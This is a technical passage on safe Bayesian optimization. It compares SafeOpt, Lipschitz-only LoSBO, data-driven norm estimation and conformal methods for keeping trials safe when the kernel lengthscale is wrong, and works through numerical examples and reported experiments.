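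The example function shows how intersecting new intervals with old ones could cause a violation after the lengthscale is shortened. Suppose SafeOpt uses the valid slope bound L = 8.5, β = 2 and a lengthscale of 1. After the measurement at 0, it certifies inputs up to 0.118 on either side. The interval at the right edge is 0.76 to 1.23, although the true value there is 0.26. SafeOpt then measures the left edge, and the user shortens the lengthscale to its true value of 0.2. The new interval at the right edge is −0.09 to 1.44, which contains the true value, but its intersection with the old one is still 0.76 to 1.23. With a lower bound of 0.76, the slope bound certifies another 0.089, so the certified safe set extends to 0.207, where the true value is −0.48.

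To withdraw a certification, the algorithm has to discard both the old intervals and the old certified safe set, and recompute them from the initial safe set and all the measurements. Keeping either one can preserve the error. The variant without L and the conformal methods described below already recompute their intervals in every round. The certified safe set can then shrink as well as grow, but SafeOpt's convergence proof assumes that the set never shrinks.

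### Starting short and lengthening later

The reverse order seems safer, where the algorithm starts with a lengthscale that is almost certainly too short and lengthens it as evidence accumulates. If the short lengthscale is well-specified, its intervals are valid, so the algorithm can keep them after switching to a longer one. Lengthening could save many trials, since crossing the flat interval took about 42 trials with a lengthscale of 0.05 and 11 with 0.2. However, it is difficult to find evidence that justifies a longer lengthscale.

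Evidence against a long lengthscale is easier to obtain. Among all functions that pass through a set of noise-free readings y, the posterior mean has the smallest norm, √(yᵀK⁻¹y), so the true function's norm must be at least this large. Tokmak and colleagues cite earlier work that also observed that the posterior mean's norm underestimates the true one. If √(yᵀK⁻¹y) exceeds the assumed norm bound B, the lengthscale and the bound can't both be right.

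This check would have helped in the example with ℓ = 1 and B = 2. After the first reading, the minimum norm is 1. The harmless reading of 0.09 at −0.472 raises it to 2.06, just above B, even though that reading fell within its two-standard-deviation interval. The user would have known something was wrong before the certified safe set extended to 1.06. But if the algorithm had tried the right edge first, the warning would have come from an unsafe trial.

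Passing the check shows only that some function within the norm bound fits the readings. The true function could still drop steeply just beyond the measured points, so passing does not justify a longer lengthscale. To justify one, the user needs an assumption that connects the measured region to the unmeasured one. For example, the user could assume that the function varies at a similar rate everywhere, or rely on a simulation that crosses the safety boundary.

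An algorithm could use a longer, fitted lengthscale without such evidence if it certified inputs with a short lengthscale and used the fitted one only to choose among the certified inputs. An error in the fitted value would then waste trials without making them unsafe.

### Four kinds of safeguard

The methods below replace a known lengthscale or norm bound with some other assumption. They also differ in what they guarantee.

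| Safeguard | What has to be true | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound over a range of lengthscales | The function is a draw from a GP, and its lengthscale is a draw from a known prior | The interval contains the function with a chosen probability | The proven multiplier is too large to use |
| Slope and noise bounds (LoSBO) | Both bounds are valid | No unsafe trial | Short steps if the bounds are loose |
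| Norm estimated from data | The kernel is right, and the function's norm is typical of randomly generated functions | No unsafe trial, with a chosen probability | Heavier computation, and short steps if the estimate is high |
| Conformal methods | Each trial reveals whether it was safe, or the noise has a known limit on its tail | The share of unsafe trials stays below a chosen limit | Some unsafe trials |

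### Allowing for a range of lengthscales

If the true lengthscale lies somewhere between a shortest and a longest value, one can build an interval wide enough for all of them. Capone and colleagues do this with the standard deviation for the shortest lengthscale, which they multiply by

γ (β + 2‖y‖/σₙ).

Here β is the largest multiplier that any single lengthscale in the range would need, ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared readings, and σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise. For one input, γ (not the information gain here) is the square root of the ratio of the longest lengthscale to the shortest. For several inputs, it is the square root of the product of these ratios. The factor γ covers the differences between the posterior standard deviations, and the term with ‖y‖ covers the differences between the posterior means.

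The method finds the range by starting from a prior over lengthscales, updating it with the data, and taking a range that contains, say, 95 per cent of the posterior probability. As the data rule out short lengthscales, the lower end of the range rises. In safe exploration, the method would therefore in effect start with a short lengthscale and lengthen it later.

In the earlier refitting example, with measurements at 0 and −0.094, maximum likelihood gave a lengthscale of 0.81, and the certified safe set included unsafe inputs. With a uniform prior on the lengthscale between 0 and 3, the narrowest interval containing 95 per cent of the posterior probability runs from 0.08 to about 2. If the confidence bounds use the mean computed with lengthscale 0.81 and twice the standard deviation computed with lengthscale 0.08, the certified safe set ends at 0.046, well inside the safe region.

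This protection disappears if the safe region is flat. After five noise-free readings of exactly 1, spaced 0.1 apart, the lower end of the range would be about 2.3, or three quarters of the prior's upper limit. This inference is correct if the function is a draw from a stationary GP, but for a machine that becomes unstable abruptly, it is the same mistake as before. Capone and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct counterpart of their method for a fixed function with a bounded norm, the setting of SafeOpt's guarantee.

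The proven multiplier is also too large to be practical. It is 206 for lengthscales between 0.1 and 1, ten readings of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and β = 2. With that multiplier, no input would count as safe, not even a measured one. Capone and colleagues note that the term with ‖y‖ can be replaced by a smaller value if the posterior means are similar. In their experiments, they set the whole multiplier to √2, or about 1.4, so the theorem does not cover the results.

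Those results are still encouraging. The researchers counted how often held-out measurements fell outside the interval on four data sets. With 850 training points from a robot arm with 21 inputs, 8 per cent did, compared with 98 per cent for a GP fitted by maximum likelihood and 76 per cent for one that averaged over lengthscales. With 50 training points from the Boston house price data, the figures were 19, 41 and 36 per cent. A miss rate of 19 per cent is too high for safe exploration, and it rose to 35 per cent with 450 training points. This is partly because the multiplier is small, since about 16 per cent of values fall more than 1.4 standard deviations from the mean even when a Gaussian prediction is correct. The researchers drew the training and test points at random from the same data, so the test did not require the model to predict beyond a safe region.

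### Certifying inputs by slope

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, does not use the GP to decide what is safe. Fiedler and colleagues designed it so that after a reading y at an input x, it certifies every input x′ for which

y − E − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ h,

where L bounds the slope of the safety function and E bounds the size of the noise. The proof takes one line. The true value at x is at least y − E, and on the way to x′ it can fall by at most L times the distance. If both bounds are valid, every trial is safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

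LoSBO uses the GP only to choose which certified input to try next. The user can therefore refit the lengthscale or change β at any time, and a bad choice affects only how well the algorithm explores. LoSBO never removes an input from its certified safe set either, but this is harmless because no certification depends on the lengthscale.

In the noise-free example with L = 8.5, the certified radius around the first reading is 0.118, whatever lengthscale the GP uses. With noise of up to 0.05 in either direction, the radius would be between 0.106 and 0.118, depending on the reading. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E where a false alarm would cause serious problems. Without the doubling, a safe input whose true value is just above the threshold could return a reading below it and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop.

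On the 100 test functions, LoSBO had no violations, and its average final score of 90.9 per cent was higher than that of SafeOpt with the true norm. Nearly a third of SafeOpt's runs failed to start exploring, compared with 0.018 per cent of LoSBO's. LoSBO's safety did not depend on β, so it could use the optimistic setting β = 2, even though that setting is invalid for these functions.

LoSBO had a valid slope bound in these tests, so the absence of violations confirms the proof but doesn't show how LoSBO behaves when L is wrong. In the example, any L below 6.7 would certify unsafe inputs after the first reading. That threshold is only 21 per cent below the true steepest slope, whereas the assumed lengthscale could be about 1.6 times too long before the first step became unsafe. A slope bound therefore doesn't necessarily tolerate more error than a lengthscale, but it has the advantage that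 an engineer can understand it and argue about it.

Tokmak and colleagues object that the slope bound L and the noise bound are usually unknown. Estimating L during the run doesn't solve this, because the trials used for the estimate would already have to be safe. In their 2025 summary of the method, Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation, and say that practitioners have to judge the assumptions case by case. A function that jumps at the edge of the safe region has no finite L, so LoSBO can't protect against such jumps either.

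LoSBO also makes less use of noisy data. SafeOpt averages repeated readings, but LoSBO applies its rule to each reading separately, so a repeat helps only if the noise happens to push it higher. Gaussian noise has no strict bound. If E were set to four standard deviations, there would be a chance of about 0.3 per cent that, at least once in 100 trials, the noise exceeds E upwards, which is the dangerous direction. LoSBO is not guaranteed to explore the whole reachable set, and its designers suspect that it would fail to explore in some cases, although they did not encounter one.

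Like SafeOpt, LoSBO needs a grid of candidate inputs, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters to tune. A second version, LoS-GP-UCB, avoids the grid. Its certified safe set is a union of balls around the measured inputs, and it searches each ball for the highest upper bound. Its safety proof is the same as LoSBO's.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues keep SafeOpt's confidence intervals but estimate the norm bound B during the run. In each round, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions from the kernel's RKHS that fit the readings so far, up to noise, and differ elsewhere. It sorts the functions by norm, discards some of the largest, and uses the largest remaining norm as B. At the settings in their experiments, the theory allows it to discard almost 80 of the 1,000. A neural network adds a second estimate that can only raise B, and the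 proof does not rely on this estimate.

At these settings, their theorem guarantees with 99 per cent confidence that the probability of all trials being safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent. The factor of 0.9 comes from the norm estimate and the 0.99 from the confidence interval. A stricter setting would keep more of the large norms and so make the algorithm more cautious. PACSBO, the 2024 forerunner by Tokmak and colleagues, had a guarantee for the norm estimate but no proof that the trials were safe.

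The guarantee assumes, as Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge, that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. This amounts to placing a prior on the safety function, but a real safety function is fixed, and nobody can sample from the distribution that produced it. If the function drops unusually steeply in a region without data, the random functions may all have smaller norms.

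The method also takes the kernel and its lengthscale as given. If the kernel is squared exponential and the lengthscale is too long, the true function may have an infinite norm. The algorithm would still return a finite B, because every random function has a finite norm. A Matérn kernel is more promising, because a high enough norm estimate (7.67 for the example function) could compensate for the wrong lengthscale. The paper mostly uses Matérn 3/2 and reports reliable bounds in practice, even when the random functions came from a larger or smaller space than the true one.

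In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too low for only two. But the test drew its inputs uniformly from the whole domain, including regions that a safe algorithm could not have entered. Readings from a flat safe region would give the estimator much less information about a drop beyond it. The algorithm also intersects its intervals over time, as SafeOpt does, so an early estimate that was too low could still affect certifications after later estimates had risen.

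The full algorithm nevertheless improved the controllers in six simulated control tasks with up to eight parameters, without violating the safety constraint. SafeOpt with a small norm bound often violated it, and in one task crashed a simulated lunar lander. The full algorithm then tuned two parameters of a controller that balances a real pendulum on a rotating arm, and all 30 iterations were safe.

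It explores faster by also estimating norms within small cubes around the measured inputs, where the function may be smoother than elsewhere. But this variation in smoothness also makes local estimates risky. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a number a at every step. With a = 0.9999 the state slowly returns to its resting point, and with a = 1.0001 it moves away exponentially. A cube that contains both values has a large local norm, but safe readings come only from the stable side, so an estimate based on them could be too low.

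### Limiting the share of unsafe trials

Conformal methods adjust a model's intervals according to how often those intervals have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to SafeOpt without assuming anything about the smoothness of the safety function. The user chooses the largest acceptable share of unsafe trials, α, and the length of the run, T. The algorithm sets β from a tally that rises after an unsafe trial and falls after a safe one. When the tally reaches 1, β becomes infinite and only the initial safe set remains certified.

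For α = 0.3, T = 50 and the update rate in their experiments, an unsafe trial raises the tally by 1.45 and a safe trial lowers it by 0.55. If the tally was 0 before an unsafe trial, the next trial has to come from the initial safe set. As long as the trials stay safe, β is 1.63, 0.45 and 0 in the three rounds after that. With β = 0, the algorithm certifies every input whose predicted mean is above the threshold. It therefore takes risks again soon after a violation, and uses much of its allowance for unsafe trials.

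With noise-free safety readings, the theorem guarantees that the share of unsafe trials over the whole run is at most α, whatever the lengthscale. When readings are noisy, the algorithm counts a trial as unsafe unless its reading is above a safety margin. For 25 trials, Gaussian noise and a 10 per cent error probability, this margin is about 2.6 noise standard deviations.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with the lengthscale that was three times too long, which had made more than 30 per cent of SafeOpt's trials unsafe. The conformal version kept unsafe trials below its limit of 30 per cent throughout the run. It reached 97.5 per cent of the best possible value after 20 trials, while SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5 per cent. With a limit of 10 per cent and runs of 20 trials, the conformal version reached about 87.5 per cent of the best possible value with the wrong lengthscale and 84.5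 per cent with the right one.

The method permits harm, since a limit of 30 per cent over 50 trials allows 15 unsafe ones. It also counts a reading just below the threshold the same as a disaster. Lowering α does not provide SafeOpt's guarantee, because the algorithm reacts only after an unsafe trial and so can't guarantee a limit lower than one violation per run. The method therefore suits tasks where a violation is a nuisance, such as recommending a film that the user dislikes, but not flying a drone that one crash would destroy.

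Some medical decisions lie between these cases. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends the method to treatments that must not be much worse than the standard of care. Nobody observes how a patient on the new treatment would have done on the standard one, so the algorithm estimates an upper limit for that outcome from earlier patients. It also lowers the permitted violation rate to allow for errors in this limit. In the paper's example of a blood pressure drug, up to 1 per cent of treatment decisions may violate the constraint, which would be five patients in a trial of 500. The algorithm also requires the earlier patients to be comparable with the new ones, or weights that correct for the differences.
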